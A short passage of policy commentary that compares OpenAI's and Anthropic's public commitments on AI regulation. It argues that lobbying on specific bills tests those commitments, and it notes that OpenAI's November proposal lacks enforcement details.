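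Brockman may have changed position, as Amodei did, and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to advocate global standards for when development should slow or stop. The test of such promises is what a company's lobbyists do when a specific bill comes up. Amodei has made that test easier to apply to Anthropic by listing in an essay what a law should contain and opposing any federal bill that would broadly override stricter state laws or weaken companies' liability for harm. If Anthropic's lobbyists later tried to remove one of the listed provisions from a bill, legislators could point to the essay. OpenAI's November proposal doesn't specify how anyone would enforce its limits, so the company could oppose almost any bill without contradicting the proposal.
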